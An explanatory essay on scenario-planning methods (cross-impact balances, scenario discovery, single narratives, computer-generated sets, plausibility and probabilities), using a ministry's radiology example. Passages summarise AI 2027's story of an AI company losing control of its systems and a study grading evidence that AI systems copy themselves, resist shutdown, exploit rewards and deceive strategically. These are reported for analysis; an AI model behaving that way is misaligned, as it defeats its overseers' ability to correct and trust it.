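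Cross-impact balances also produce only a set of end states. The totals don't show how dozens of suppliers become two, so somebody still has to write that story. For a ministry with one afternoon, the grid is the better choice. Cross-impact balances are worth the extra work when more than two uncertainties matter, when they affect one another, and when outsiders will want to check the reasoning. The Centre for Future Generations was in that position, and a table of scores would have let readers see more of the judgement behind its ten narratives.

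### Starting from a plan that fails

With both the grid and cross-impact balances, analysts describe the world first and consider the decision afterwards. In *scenario discovery*, which researchers at RAND developed in the 2000s, analysts start with a plan and look for the conditions under which it fails.

Suppose the ministry plans to keep the same number of radiologists and buy AI tools that help them read scans faster. Its analysts build a simple computer model of the service with several uncertain inputs, such as how fast demand for scans grows, what share of scans AI can read alone, what the software costs and how many radiologists retire early. They choose a range for each input and run the model 10,000 times, varying the inputs within those ranges. They count a run as a failure if the average wait in 2032 is more than six weeks. Say 1,800 runs fail.

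Software then looks for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share. A common technique starts with all 10,000 runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice off the top or bottom of one input's range, choosing whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures among the runs that remain. It might stop at two conditions, that demand grows by more than 4% a year and that AI reads fewer than a fifth of scans alone. If 1,600 runs meet both conditions and 1,350 of them are failures, analysts report two figures:

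- *Density* is the share of runs inside the conditions that fail, here 1,350 out of 1,600, or 84%.
- *Coverage* is the share of all failures that the conditions capture, here 1,350 out of 1,800, or 75%.

Trimming further usually raises density and lowers coverage, so the analysts have to choose where to stop. They also want few conditions, because a director can remember two but not seven. The two conditions become a scenario, and the ministry can write a story about how both might come true. The ministry has also learned that early retirement and the price of software hardly affect waiting times, which it might not have guessed.

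The 1,800 failures don't mean that the plan has an 18% chance of failing, because the analysts chose the ranges and how to spread the runs across them. A wider range for demand would have produced more failures.

Scenario discovery works better than the grid when there is a definite plan to test and a model that people believe. It suits water supply, electricity networks and hospital queues, which consist largely of flows and capacities. It does badly when the outcome depends on something missing from the model. For example, a plan may fail because patients refuse to accept a machine's verdict, a possibility that none of the 10,000 runs included. A group discussing drivers would have listed patients' trust as one of them.

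### One detailed story

The third alternative follows one path in detail instead of covering a range of futures. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, which five authors published in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a small research group. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company whose AI systems take over more and more of its research during 2027, while a Chinese rival tries to catch up.

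The five authors wrote AI 2027 in order, one period after another, until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again. By their account, they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They reached a disaster in which the leading AI company keeps racing and loses control of its systems, which eventually kill nearly everyone. Because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, they went back to a decision in the autumn of 2027 and wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises. In that branch the company slows down and regains control, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the five, rewrote the text to make it more readable.

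Several forecasts lay behind the story. One estimated how much computing power AI companies would have. Another used two models to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers at a leading company. The first model extended the trend in how long a task AI can complete, and the second started from performance on a test and added time for the gaps between the test and real work. A third forecast estimated how quickly progress would speed up after that. For each further stage, it took the time human researchers would need on their own and divided it by how much AI would accelerate them. Other supplements covered what goals the AI systems might acquire and how easily spies could steal the systems. The authors' typical estimate of when very capable AI would arrive was somewhat later than the date in the story.

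Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues chose one path because they wanted to commit themselves to particulars. When announcing the sequel in *AI 2040* (2026), they wrote that the point was to "work things out step by step" instead of relying on abstractions such as doom or utopia. Someone who writes that an AI system escapes in a certain month has to say who was watching it and why they missed the escape. A scenario grid developed in fifteen minutes per corner rarely reaches that level of detail.

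The two endings share every assumption about technology up to the autumn of 2027 and differ over what people then decide, so they aren't a scenario set like the ministry's four stories. Neither covers the possibility that AI won't automate its own research so soon. *AI 2027* resembles Shell's 1973 scenarios, which predicted a disruption and left open how managers would get through it. Because it is a forecast in the form of a story, readers have argued over it as a forecast.

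The sequel, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, instead describes a future its authors recommend, called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes humans in every way. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030.

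The text contains both a recommendation and a prediction, and a reader has to separate them. The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A, but they predict what would follow if governments did, so that part of the story is a conditional forecast. In the vocabulary of possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures, the deal is preferable and, the authors think, plausible enough to aim for. Its consequences are meant to be probable, given the deal. The authors compare Plan A with four other courses that the United States might take. They test a policy by trying to write a detailed, believable story in which it works and noticing where that becomes difficult, a method they call "scenario scrutiny". They think most proposals for AI policy would fail this test.

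This is a good test, but a plan can easily pass it by accident when the people who like the plan also write the story. In *AI 2040* the governments act only just in time, which is more honest than a smooth success, but they still act. A reader commenting on the announcement objected that the scenario left out the possibility of the American government taking over the AI companies. Writers can finish a single story without noticing an omission like that, while a group that lists its drivers first has some chance of catching it.

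A detailed story is better than a grid for finding the weak step in a plan. The ministry could write out the Toll Road scenario month by month, assuming it had signed the contract it most wants. Around the first renewal, it would have to explain what the hospitals do when the price rises by half, and whether they still have enough specialists to refuse the increase. The ministry would still need its other three stories, since a contract that works in Toll Road may be a poor one in Motorway.

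### Sets that a computer generates

Computers can also produce whole sets of scenarios, in at least two quite different ways. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that uses automated planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions. The program contains no language model.

An analyst writes down the actors, what each of them wants, the events that can happen, and what each event requires and changes. The analyst also lists what the organisation cares about, which uncertainties should distinguish the scenarios, and what the organisation currently expects. The program then searches all sequences of events up to a fixed length and keeps those that meet several rules. Every action must serve the actor who takes it, help set up something that does, or respond to an earlier action against that actor. Events must connect with one another. Something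 the organisation cares about must change, and the outcome must differ from what the organisation expected. The program returns one of the remaining sequences for each distinct outcome.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 problem. When the program allows at most three events, it finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the oil producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers split and the importing economy grows. When a fourth event is allowed, the program rejects a sequence in which the producers impose an embargo and then split, because the analyst has specified that an embargo needs a united cartel.

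They then tried it on real conflicts, starting from the state of the world on 1 January 2021. They took six countries (China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States), wrote 65 types of event, and used machine-coded news reports to set the starting relations. Six countries make 15 pairs, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of wars are possible. With a limit of five events, the program returned eight scenarios in about eight seconds on a laptop. Across the eight scenarios, five pairs of countries went to war. Three of those pairs fought within the next five years (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs did.

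That striking score is weak evidence that the program could have helped anyone in 2021, because the researchers wrote the rules and chose the countries in 2026, when they knew which wars had happened. They present the comparison as an illustration. Many diplomats in 2021 would have named the same three pairs. The stories are also less convincing than the outcomes. For example, in the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine appeals to Iran for help.

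A second trial, on shipping routes, showed how much the results depend on the analyst. The program's scenarios for the Suez Canal included container ships diverting round Africa, as they did from December 2023. They didn't include the European factories that stopped work a month later for lack of parts, because that needed a longer chain of events than the limit allowed. The scenarios for Panama couldn't include the shipping line that moved its cargo across the country by rail, because nobody had put a railway in the model. Raising the limit allows longer chains of events but doesn't add anything missing from the model. In the conflict case, raising it from five events to seven increased the number of scenarios from 8 to 11, and the new ones included the Russia–Ukraine and Iran–US wars together.

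Language models, by contrast, can write about railways without being given facts about them or a formal description of the subject. However, Abdelwahed and colleagues say that the models' stories read smoothly but often fail to stay consistent. They cite research from 2024 and 2025 on models that are now well out of date.

One way round this is to have a language model supply the judgements and ordinary software check them. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) does this for Germany's energy transition to 2050. One model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, simulated five experts who argued with one another, chose 15 factors with three states each, and filled in 1,890 cross-impact scores, each with a confidence level. That is far more scores than most human panels would complete. Software then ran the system 10,000 times from 2025 to 2050,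 varying the scores according to their confidence levels and adding random shocks.

The transcripts come to more than 250,000 words, so a patient reader can trace every score. But one model played all five characters, so they share its errors, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people. Ten simulated stakeholders then chose one preferred pathway from the 10,000 runs, and a final simulated panel converted it into numbers for energy models. In that pathway, German climate policy tightens only in 2045 because of a random draw in that run. A minister who saw only the finished storyline could easily mistake that date for a conclusion of the analysis.

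Most practitioners use language models more modestly. In mid-2025 the World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight experts in 55 countries. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), two-thirds used AI in their work. Of those, 69% used it to analyse trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for early signs of change. When users named the main benefit, 39% said it saved time and only 10% mentioned better scenario-building. Many respondents complained of invented facts and bias, and some thought AI relied too heavily on existing knowledge to imagine change well. The respondents came from the networks of the two organisations and of a third in Dubai, so they were probably keener on new methods than the average planner. Even among them, 53% of those in the public sector thought they had the skills to use AI for foresight, compared with 93% in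 the private sector.

*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) used a language model to write 8,356 short scenarios of what could go wrong when AI agents do people's jobs. Forty-five workers judged a sample from their own occupations and gave the scenarios a respectable 3.7 out of 5 for usefulness. The scenarios described single risks rather than sets of contrasting futures, and the score would mean more alongside ratings of scenarios written by people.

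Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, found that models given the same news articles predicted events less accurately when the prompt asked for a narrative. Because a model's plausible story is not its best forecast, anyone who wants both a scenario and an estimate of its likelihood should ask for them separately.

A language model would be most useful to the ministry for the tedious part of cross-impact balances. It could draft all 270 scores, with reasons, in a few minutes, and software could show which scores determine whether a story stays in the set. The group could then spend its afternoon debating those scores, starting with whether two companies could collect enough scans on their own.

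## Checking whether a scenario is plausible

Changing one cross-impact score lets Toll Road pass the consistency test, but passing only means that the parts of the story fit together. A story in which every British patient flies to Portugal for scans by 2032 could be equally consistent, but no ministry would plan for it. A plausibility check has to compare the story with the real world.

Plausibility has become a central guiding idea in government foresight over the past decade, but researchers have rarely studied how planners apply it, according to *‘It’s All about What’s Possible’*, a study based on six months of observing the German armed forces' Future Analysis Unit. If a plausible scenario is one credible enough to be worth preparing for, someone still has to decide how credible is enough and how to check whether a scenario meets that standard.

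### Looking for evidence

In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), Wiek and colleagues argue that a scenario is plausible enough when there is sufficient evidence to consider it "occurrable". They wanted to separate this from whether it is probable, consistent or desirable. They drew up a set of indications of plausibility and illustrated them with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona.

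For Toll Road, the ministry could look for a country or industry where two suppliers with huge private data collections raised their prices steeply once customers depended on them. Such a case would make the step easier to believe, though it wouldn't prove that the same thing will happen to scans.

Evidence gets scarcer as a story moves away from the present. In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann points out that "plausible" is hard to define for the world we live in and harder still for a world we have imagined. He calls plausibility in an imagined world "plausibility squared". To judge the price rise in Toll Road, the ministry's group first has to accept a world in which two companies read most scans, and then guess how hospitals in that world would behave, although nothing observable in 2027 bears directly on that guess.

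### A rubric for evidence about AI

Some researchers have made the search for evidence a formal procedure. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) applied one to the fear that developers will become unable to predict or steer their own AI systems. They focused mainly on systems that resist correction because staying in operation and gaining resources would help them reach almost any goal.

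They drew on published accounts of how this might happen to list eight properties that such a system would need: acting autonomously, copying itself to other computers, pursuing a wrong goal that training had failed to reveal, persuading people, exploiting flaws in its rewards, resisting shutdown, knowing its own situation, and deceiving people strategically. They then collected 19 experimental studies. Some dealt with several properties, which gave 25 pairs of study and property to assess.

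Three of the authors scored every pair separately on three kinds of validity, and a majority vote settled the score:

- *Construct validity*: does the experiment measure the property it is supposed to measure? A model that seems to know it is being tested may only remember the test questions from its training.
- *Content validity*: does the experiment cover all the important parts of the property?
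- *External validity*: would the result hold outside the laboratory?

Each score was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient". The three scores together gave the study its grade for that property:

| Scores for one study | Study finds the property | Study finds it absent |
|---|---|---|
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |
| At least two "proceed with caution", no "insufficient" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
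| At least two "reasonable", no "insufficient" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |

Uuk and colleagues then combined the grades for each property. Of the seven studies on strategic deception, four were graded weakly plausible, two speculative and one weakly implausible, so they rated the property weakly plausible overall. Self-copying had one weak study on each side, and they rated it speculative. On whether a model knows its own situation, one unusually careful study found that models failed the tests, which led to a grade of "highly implausible". Two weaker studies pointed the other way, so the property was rated weakly implausible overall. They rated the other five properties, and loss of control in general, weakly plausible.

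The label "weakly plausible" describes how good the evidence is and which way it points. Uuk and colleagues warn that it doesn't mean the danger is unlikely, though many readers will probably take it that way.

The grades also depend on how strict the raters are. All three agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and at least two agreed on all the others except one, about whether a study had really measured deception. But 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so much of the agreement came from raters choosing the middle option. The researchers worked out that stricter raters might have graded six of the eight properties as speculative. More generous raters might have graded autonomy and deception as highly plausible, and moved situational awareness from implausible to plausible.

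The evidence is also old for a fast-moving subject. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their grade for how well models know their own situation is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. They add that some experiments can never be realistic, because nobody should release a dangerous system to see what it does. Their grading rules reduce this problem, since a study needs only two "reasonable" scores for the top grade, even if its setting is unrealistic.

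For a scenario planner, the bigger gap is that the rubric covers only the elements of a story. Uuk and colleagues deliberately don't combine the eight properties into a judgement about loss of control, because nobody has a validated model of how they fit together. Even if all eight are highly plausible, a particular story about an escaping AI could still depend on an absurd step. The procedure's main advantage is that a critic can object to a particular score instead of arguing about the whole conclusion.

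### Arguing it out

Three careful readers can disagree about one experiment, so a group is likely to disagree more about an entire future. Some researchers consider this disagreement useful. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes NanoFutures, an American project that wrote scenarios about the social, political and ethical effects of nanotechnology and asked the public which futures it preferred. As the title suggests, the project's staff had to negotiate what counted as plausible.

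Urueña López (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, distinguishes two uses of plausibility. A group can use it to limit which scenarios it accepts, or to help people imagine and examine futures. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, argues that the critical value of such exercises may lie in letting a wide range of people scrutinise and negotiate how plausible and desirable each future is.

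When the hospital buyer questioned the Toll Road scenario, for example, the ministry's group kept it, looked for the missing fact and improved the story.

When a group negotiates whether a scenario is plausible, the result depends on who takes part. Radiologists might agree that no hospital will ever let AI read scans alone, while software salespeople might agree on the opposite, and neither agreement would be evidence about 2032. Rank matters too, because junior staff rarely tell a director that the director's preferred scenario is implausible. Arguing about a scenario is a good way to find its weak step, and someone should then look for evidence about that step.

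### How surprised would you be?

Sometimes there is no evidence to look for, because nothing like a given step in the scenario has ever happened. For such cases, James Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* recommends a method that the economist G. L. S. Shackle developed in the 1940s and 1950s. Shackle wrote to Shell's chief economist, Michael Jefferson, about the "essential unity" between his ideas and Shell's scenario practice.

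Shackle was interested in what he called *crucial decisions*, which change the circumstances in which people make them and so can never be repeated. If the ministry signs a national contract with one software company, the other companies may leave the market, and the ministry can't go back and try one of them instead. It also has no series of similar decisions from which to work out how often such contracts go well.

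Shackle asked how surprised you would be if an outcome happened while you still saw the world as you do today, rather than how likely the outcome is. Surprise ranges from zero, for something that seems perfectly possible, to a maximum, for something that would astonish you. You judge it by considering the obstacles to the outcome and what would help bring it about.

Suppose the ministry's group asks who will supply its software in 2032. At first it considers only two outcomes, many suppliers or few. Then somebody suggests that the government might build its own software. The table shows how surprising the group might find each outcome before and after the suggestion, on a scale from 0 to 10.

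| Outcome | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise before | Surprise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many suppliers | 60% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Few suppliers | 40% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Government builds its own | – | 20% | – | 3 |

Probabilities must add up to 100%, so a new outcome can only get a share if the others lose some of theirs. Degrees of surprise have no fixed total, because each one measures only the obstacles to its own outcome. Neither heads nor tails would surprise you in a coin toss, so both get zero. Thinking of a third supplier puts no new obstacle in front of the other two, so their degrees of surprise don't change. Shackle thought degrees of surprise suited an uncertain future better than probabilities, because people keep thinking of outcomes they had missed.

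A defender of probabilities can reply that the group should have set aside some probability for "none of the above". If it had started with 50% for many suppliers, 30% for few and 20% for that category, the government's share could have come out of the 20% without changing the other figures. Shackle regarded such a category as only an admission that the list was incomplete. Derbyshire adds that the forecaster would still have to revise the probabilities whenever someone identified a new outcome. That seems a minor objection, because people ought to revise their estimates when they think of something new. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how much probability to give the category.

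Shackle's scale also has a weakness. The group gives zero to both a future with many suppliers and one with few, so the scores don't show which is more likely, and someone who can prepare for only one future needs to know that.

Shackle also used surprise to choose between options. For each option, you pick the one possible gain and the one possible loss that hold your attention most, given their size and how surprising they would be. You then compare these pairs and ignore the outcomes in between. For a long contract, the ministry's gain might be the end of waiting lists, and its loss might be a steep price rise after most of its specialists had left. Derbyshire sees a close resemblance to intuitive logics, in which groups also choose extreme but plausible outcomes.

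The question about obstacles is the most useful part in practice. Peter Earl and Bruce Littleboy, who wrote the book on Shackle that Derbyshire draws on, saw that a group could go on forever asking what stands in the way, what could remove that obstacle, what would prevent its removal, and so on. A planning group can reasonably stop when it reaches a fact it can look up, as the ministry's group did with the three-year approval.

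### What people do when they judge

These methods all describe how people should judge plausibility, while *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios* (Schmidt-Scheele, 2020) examines how scenario users actually judge it. The book draws hypotheses from the philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tests the main ones in an experiment with quantitative and qualitative results. It ends by mapping what can make a scenario seem plausible and explaining how people's assessments vary with the method used to build it. A ministry's choice between a grid and a cross-impact table therefore also affects how credible readers find the result.

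Users also decide which scenarios to look at. Braunreiter et al. (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status quo*, found that executives at Swiss energy utilities often kept to a few of the many published scenarios available. Because the models behind the scenarios were so complicated, the executives chose partly by whether they knew the publisher and its style of report. This saves time, but it works against considering a broad range of futures.

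The main objection to plausibility as a test is that people often use the word to mean "like the present". Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this on 264 British and other English-speaking graduates recruited online. Each participant saw diagrams of the causes behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, along with the current figures. The researchers then asked one group for "plausible" high and low figures some months ahead, another for "probable" ones and a third for "surprising" ones.

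For house prices, the average gap between the high and low figures was about £76,000 in the "probable" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £193,000 in the "surprising" group. The small difference between "probable" and "plausible" was barely statistically significant. For COVID deaths, those two groups did not differ significantly. The "surprising" group again gave a wider range, although a few very large guesses seem to have raised its average.

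In a questionnaire afterwards, however, participants in the "plausible" group connected the word with coherent causes, a compelling story and the absence of obstacles, and mostly kept these apart from being likely. They did not simply confuse the two words, yet they still gave nearly the same figures. Derbyshire and colleagues think this is because both words make people look to the past and to what they already know.

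The researchers suggest that planners should therefore ask for surprising futures, but the experiment is much better evidence that the word "plausible" does little to stretch people's thinking than that "surprising" would improve their plans. Someone asked for a surprising number will naturally name an extreme one, and a wider range isn't necessarily more useful. The participants also worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas a planning group argues for days.

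### The future that NASA's leaders threw out

Dismissing scenarios as unrealistic can harm an organisation, as it did at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston. The centre had long built its strategies around destinations in space, which changed with the priorities of successive presidents. In 2005 its director requested a twenty-year strategy, and NASA's Advanced Planning Office wanted scenarios for it that reflected the growing capabilities of companies and other countries. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, and they rejected a set of scenarios in 2006.

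The centre concentrated on managing programmes in one of the three futures, excelled at operations in another, and became an "integrator" linking NASA with outside partners in the third. The alternatives the leaders wrote for themselves were again based on destinations.

According to the case study, as summarised by Chermack and colleagues, the leaders judged the future by its resemblance to what they knew, by what came easily to mind, and by starting from the present and adjusting too little. The centre's culture and hierarchy made this worse. Even so, people began to take up the integrator idea during the retreat. The centre later formed alliances, started working with industry and created the post of chief technologist, and its staff adopted the vocabulary of the scenarios. In May 2020 a SpaceX capsule carried two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station, well within the twenty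 years the director had asked about.

The leaders had some reason for doubt at the time. In 2004 a privately built craft, SpaceShipOne, had taken a pilot briefly into space, but reaching orbit requires far more energy, and no company had sent people there. Anyone grading the evidence as Uuk and colleagues do would probably have called the integrator future speculative. Shackle's question about obstacles would have been more useful to the leaders. The obstacles were engineering, money and finding a customer, not the laws of physics. The most obvious customer was NASA, the leaders' own agency, so they could help decide an outcome they were treating as a given.

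One case is weak evidence, though, and this one is well known partly because the leaders turned out to be wrong. Few articles describe leaders who rightly rejected an implausible scenario. The case study may also give the scenarios too much credit for the later changes, since NASA retired the space shuttle in 2011 and would have needed other ways to reach the station anyway.

### Checks that let unfamiliar futures through

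Dropping plausibility altogether in response to this objection would be a mistake, because far too many things are possible. Hopster, writing about how moral values might change, argues that scenarios need some requirement of plausibility because possibilities with no serious chance of coming true only distract people, although few researchers have worked out what that requirement should be.

It is better to ask different questions at different stages. While inventing scenarios, a group can ask what would surprise it. When choosing among them, it can ask what stands in the way of each and reject only those with an obstacle that can't be removed in time.

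The group should also state its assumptions. The Tyndall Centre, a British climate research group, compared more than 80 UK energy scenarios from 2000 to 2009 with what happened. Its report (Tyndall Centre, 2026) warns that assumptions about what counts as plausible are not always explicit, and that the institutions, models and people behind a scenario shape those assumptions.

A reader can apply the following checks to anyone's scenario:

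1. *Find the step you believe least.* Write out the story as a chain of events. If one link is incredible, good evidence for the others won't save it.
2. *Look for something similar that has happened* in another country, industry or period. Note whether you found evidence against the step or simply found nothing, because NASA's leaders seem to have treated the two as the same.
3. *Ask what stands in the way and whether it could be gone before the story ends.* Training a radiologist takes about a decade, so a scenario in which the ministry doubles their number by 2032 with newly trained staff fails. Prices, rules and habits can change faster.
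4. *Check whether the obstacle is your own decision.* If it is, you can't use it to reject the scenario.
5. *Put the future you expect through the same checks.* Shell's planners did this to business as usual and found that it needed three miracles. The ministry should ask what would have to go right for a specialist still to be checking every scan in 2032.
6. *Have people write down their judgements before they discuss them.* Include somebody who would benefit if the scenario came true, since the people who would lose from it are usually already in the room.
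7. *Record why you rejected a scenario and what would change your mind.* The leaders in Houston could have written "no company has put a person in orbit" next to the integrator future and looked at the note again every year.

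## Deciding whether to give scenarios probabilities

A scenario can pass all these checks and still be very unlikely. When the hospital buyer questioned Toll Road, the ministry's group added a three-year wait for approval. That made the story easier to believe but also added one more thing that has to come true.

### What each added detail costs

The chance that two things both happen can't be greater than the chance of either one. This is the *conjunction rule*, and for a story with several steps it works as a multiplication:

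P(whole story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

No factor can exceed 1, so adding a step lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged. Five independent steps with an 80% chance each give 0.8⁵, or 33%. Ten steps at 90% give 35%, so halving the risk at each step while doubling the number of steps barely raises the probability. Twenty steps at 80% give about 1%.

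The steps in a good scenario aren't independent, because the writer has tried to make each one cause the next. If a price rise is nearly certain once two companies control a market, adding it barely lowers the scenario's probability. But most steps lower it more than that, and a long scenario has dozens of them. Even someone who knows nothing about AI can be confident that *AI 2027*, with its detailed account of a single year, won't come true exactly as written. People often mistakenly judge a detailed story to be more likely than the same story with fewer details, so it is worth calculating the probability on paper.

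### From four stories to four regions

Toll Road represents a range of similar futures. If two companies raised their prices by a third instead of a half, hospitals would have much the same problem and need the same preparations. The ministry should therefore ask how likely it is that one of these futures will happen, rather than whether Toll Road will come true in every detail.

The group can't yet assign probabilities to the scenarios in the grid, because its definitions leave gaps. "Many" meant at least six suppliers and "few" meant one or two, so a market with four suppliers is neither. If AI read a third of routine scans alone, progress would be neither "fast" nor "slow". These gaps didn't matter while the group only wanted contrasting stories, but probabilities add up to 100% only if the scenarios cover every possible outcome and don't overlap. The group therefore redraws the boundaries.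 Progress is now "fast" if AI reads more than half of routine scans alone in 2032, and otherwise "slow". Suppliers are "many" if there are at least four, and otherwise "few".

The group gives fast progress a 40% chance. It gives many suppliers 50%, as it did after somebody suggested that the government might build its own software. It has already judged the two axes to be roughly independent, so it can multiply:

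| Region | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway (fast, many) | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Toll Road (fast, few) | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Country Lanes (slow, many) | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |
| Single Track (slow, few) | 0.6 × 0.5 | 30% |

If the group decided that fast progress would favour a few rich companies, it would have to replace the 50% in the fast rows. For example, if it put the chance of many suppliers given fast progress at 35%, Motorway would fall to 14% and Toll Road would rise to 26%.

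Toll Road as the group wrote it is a tiny part of its region. Suppose the group estimates the following chances, each one assuming that everything before it has happened:

- the world is in the Toll Road region: 20%
- the suppliers are two private companies: 50%
- rivals can't compete because they lack patients' images: 50%
- hospitals that use the systems have almost no waiting lists by 2031: 60%
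- both companies raise prices by half when the first contracts come up for renewal: 30%
- a new rival would need three years to win approval: 50%

The product is 0.45%, or about 1 in 220. The region is 44 times as likely, at about 20%. A director would probably drop Toll Road after hearing the first figure but ask for a plan after hearing the second.

A region can also contain futures that its story represents badly. If the government builds its own software, there is one supplier, so that future counts as Toll Road, even though no company can raise prices by half. If the group thinks that a large part of the region consists of such futures, it needs a fifth story. The best boundaries put futures that call for the same preparations in the same region.

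### The climate dispute of 2001

The best-known argument about putting numbers on scenarios took place in climate science. In 2000 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. They formed four families, which differed in whether people put economic growth or the environment first and in whether the world became more global or more regional. The panel considered all the scenarios equally sound and gave none of them a probability. In 2001 it combined them with climate models and projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C from 1990 to 2100. Readers could not tell which part of this range was most likely.

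Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, thought that scenarios without probabilities left out half of what governments needed, because risk combines what can happen with how likely it is. Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, a *Nature* commentary published that May, that people had to assess how likely warming was before they could combat it sensibly. He added that if the people who knew most about emissions wouldn't estimate the odds, people who knew much less would.

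Two of the scenario writers, Arnulf Grübler and team leader Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied in *Nature* in July and refused to assign probabilities. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and nobody can run the twenty-first century more than once. Emissions depend on a long chain of human choices, each of which affects later ones. In their view, scenario writers can only follow different assumptions through consistently, and attaching probabilities would make expert opinion look like measurement.

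Grübler and Nakicenovic disagreed with Schneider partly about what a probability is. They treated it as a frequency, so a unique future could not have one. Schneider thought it could also be an informed person's degree of belief, based on the available evidence and revised when that evidence changes. No data about emissions could settle this disagreement. But the frequency view would also rule out giving odds on an election, which people do usefully all the time.

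Schneider's prediction about readers came true later that July, when the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a probability range in *Science*. They treated the scenarios as equally likely, allowed for uncertainty about how the climate would respond, and concluded that without climate policies there was a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C. But the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* had called the scenarios equally sound, which does not mean equally likely. The number of scenarios in each family reflected how the modelling teams had divided up the work, so it was little guide to how likely that family was.

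Some researchers then found a better way to use probabilities, by applying them to the outcomes of each scenario. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of “dangerous” climate change and emissions pathways*, estimated how likely each of a range of possible emissions pathways was to keep the world below dangerous thresholds. They assigned probabilities to the climate's response, for which there is physical evidence, and treated emissions as a decision, so they did not have to guess which pathway governments would choose.

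By its next assessment, the IPCC (2007) was citing several results of this kind. In one of them, stabilising carbon dioxide near 450 parts per million led 5% of a set of climate model runs past a threshold for the loss of ice in West Antarctica. (This is a 5% chance only if the researchers varied the model's settings in proportion to what they believed about the real climate, the same caution that applies to counting failed runs in scenario discovery.)

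The question of whether to assign probabilities came up again with the next generation of scenarios, which also had none. Many researchers and journalists treated the one with the highest emissions as "business as usual". In 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that its creators had meant it as an unlikely, high-risk case. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, because of changes in the energy industry. Given no probabilities, readers had for years assumed the scenario was much more likely than that.

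### How strong the arguments are

The climate dispute suggests that readers use probabilities even when scenario writers leave them out. Leaving them out hurts readers who have no basis for an estimate and give every scenario the same weight. One argument for omitting probabilities is that readers may estimate better than the writers, who have spent months on their scenarios and grown fond of them. An investor may also know things about a market that the writers don't. But such readers lose nothing by seeing the writers' figures, because they can disagree with them.

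Limited resources are another reason to give scenarios probabilities. The ministry can't prepare equally well for all four regions, and however it divides its budget, it acts as if it had some view of their likelihoods. It is better to state that view so that others can challenge it. But the ministry needs numbers only for some choices, because some preparations are worthwhile in every region and others are worthwhile over such a wide range of probabilities that the exact figure doesn't matter.

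Critics, however, worry about false precision. "20%" looks like a measurement, even if it is only what eight people agreed on in a meeting. The ministry can reduce the problem by reporting the spread of their estimates, perhaps 10% to 35%. Replacing the number with "plausible" doesn't make the judgement more precise, because the word can cover everything from 3% to 60%. People can also score a number once the outcome is known, which they can't do with "plausible".

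Probabilities may also draw attention to the most likely scenario and away from the others. The director might see 30% next to Country Lanes and Single Track and stop reading. The director can avoid this by considering what each region would cost. A 20% chance of losing £500 million should be more worrying than a 30% chance of losing £100 million. People don't reliably weigh losses by their probability, so the concern about attention is reasonable, but leaving out probabilities doesn't keep attention broad either. The Swiss energy executives kept to a few familiar scenarios without being given any probabilities.

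The most serious objection is the lack of base rates, meaning records of how often similar things have happened. Shackle's crucial decisions have none, but parts of the ministry's question do. The ministry could look up how long medical software usually takes to win approval, or how often markets with high entry costs end up with three suppliers or fewer. These records help with suppliers but hardly at all with the speed of AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, both specialists and people with outstanding forecasting records underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. An estimate of AI's speed therefore deserves less trust than an estimate of approval times, even if both look equally exact.

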